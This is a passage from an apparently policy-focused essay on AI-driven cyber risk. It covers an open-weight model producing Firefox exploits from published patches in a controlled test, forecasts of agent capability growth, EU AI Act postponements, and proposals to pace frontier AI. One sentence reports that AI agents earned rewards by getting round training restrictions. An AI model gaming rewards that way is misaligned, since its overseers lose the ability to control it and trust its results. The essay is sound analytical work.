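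Open-weight models help defenders too, as they did in Hugging Face's investigation. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly people can use what the models find.

### A race over a published repair

A test in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small scale. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, and some repairs appear there before users receive the update that contains them. An attacker who compares the code before and after a repair can work out the flaw, then attack everyone who still has the old version.

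When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 repairs in that state, it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In an example that Lambert quotes, a user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to copy files from their computer. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The attacks took place only in a controlled test, and a real criminal would also have to get people to visit the page.

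In such a race the defender already has a fix, and loses only if it reaches users too late. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. The NCSC now asks organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. They can do that for a browser, but some factory and hospital equipment takes much longer because the owner has to test the fix, find a time to stop the machine, and sometimes replace it.

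### What happens during eighteen months of preparation

The rate of progress matters in itself because much defensive work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. If preparation takes P months and agents' time horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(P/D) before the defence is ready. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month programme spans five doublings, so a 40-hour horizon at the start would grow 32-fold to 1,280 hours by the end.

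| Time to prepare | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve it, so it would have been a useful test of the best models a few months earlier. The NCSC similarly warns that any analysis an organisation made of its cyber risks in 2025 or before is now probably out of date. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

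A time horizon 32 times as long doesn't make an agent 32 times as dangerous, because some defences depend little on the attacker's skill. Disconnecting a forgotten server from the internet protects it from weak and strong agents alike, and an offline backup survives a successful attack. Software that recognises today's agents by their noisy behaviour will probably become outdated sooner. For a programme that takes 18 months, this is a reason to favour defences that remove an agent's opportunities over those that assume a particular level of ability.

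Faster progress also shortens the delay from a given improvement in defences. Suppose that new defences make a 2,000-hour harmful project as hard as an 8,000-hour one. Agents then need two more doublings to complete it, which take about seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. At the faster rate, agents reach 2,000 hours in 20 months, so defences that are ready in 18 months delay the project until about month 27. If the defences take 24 months, agents can do the original project for the four months before the defences are ready.

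Waiting for a demonstration is therefore risky. Suppose closed models show a new ability six months before open-weight models have it, and the defence takes 18 months to build. To have the defence ready by the time open-weight models catch up, defenders would have to start a year before anyone has seen the ability. They would be acting on a forecast, which is hard to justify to a board or a parliament.

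Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run electricity or water supplies, will have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and protect the systems against attack. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into certain regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

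The 16-month postponement of the main duties spans 4.4 doublings, or 22-fold growth. From the present horizon of 40 hours, agents would reach about 400 hours by December 2027 and 1,900 hours by August 2028, almost the 2,000 hours of the invented year-long project. The duties would still be useful then, because a requirement for human oversight would still apply as agents improve. But a test or technical standard written for the agents of 2026 may be of little use by the time companies have to meet it. And because the duties fall on companies that supply and use AI lawfully, they would do little about a criminal with a downloaded model.

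### Proposals to slow the leaders down

If defences can't be built much sooner, developers could allow more time for them by improving models more slowly. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is one proposal of this kind. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific one, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under it, leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

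Slowing growth is more effective than a single pause, according to the formula for the time left. A six-month pause delays the 2,000-hour project by six months, or less if researchers save up ideas during the pause and use them quickly afterwards. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months delays it by 20 months.

An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that companies can check. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about eight, and better models score lower. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to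 manipulate, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is serious. A company at its perplexity limit could keep making its agents better at long tasks through reinforcement learning, without making them much better at predicting text. It would then rely more on the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents sometimes earned rewards for getting round restrictions. A limit on training computation could also let agents keep improving. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better methods have dominated recent progress. Time horizons measure agents' work more directly, but METR's current difficulties with very long tasks would make a precise limit hard to enforce.

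Competitors who agree to slow down may also face legal trouble. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Governments could remove this obstacle by exempting such agreements or imposing limits themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the policy more broadly. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, according to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reaches a similar conclusion about policy from the opposite premise, arguing that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Slower progress would delay defensive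 tools as well as offensive ones. Chismon's account suggests that defenders would still gain on balance, because much of their work is replacing old systems and deciding which automated changes are safe, and better models speed that up only a little.

Developers who don't join the slowdown are a bigger problem. Suppose the leading companies slow their doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, while open-weight developers start 6.5 months behind and keep doubling every 3.6. The open-weight developers would catch up after 13 months and reach 2,000 hours in about 27, compared with 20 for the leaders if nobody had slowed down. The slowdown would delay the first model able to do the project by only the original lag of 6.5 months, and anyone could download that model. With a three-month lag, the delay would be three months. It could be longer if open-weight developers depend on imitating the leaders'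 models and methods, because they would then slow down too.
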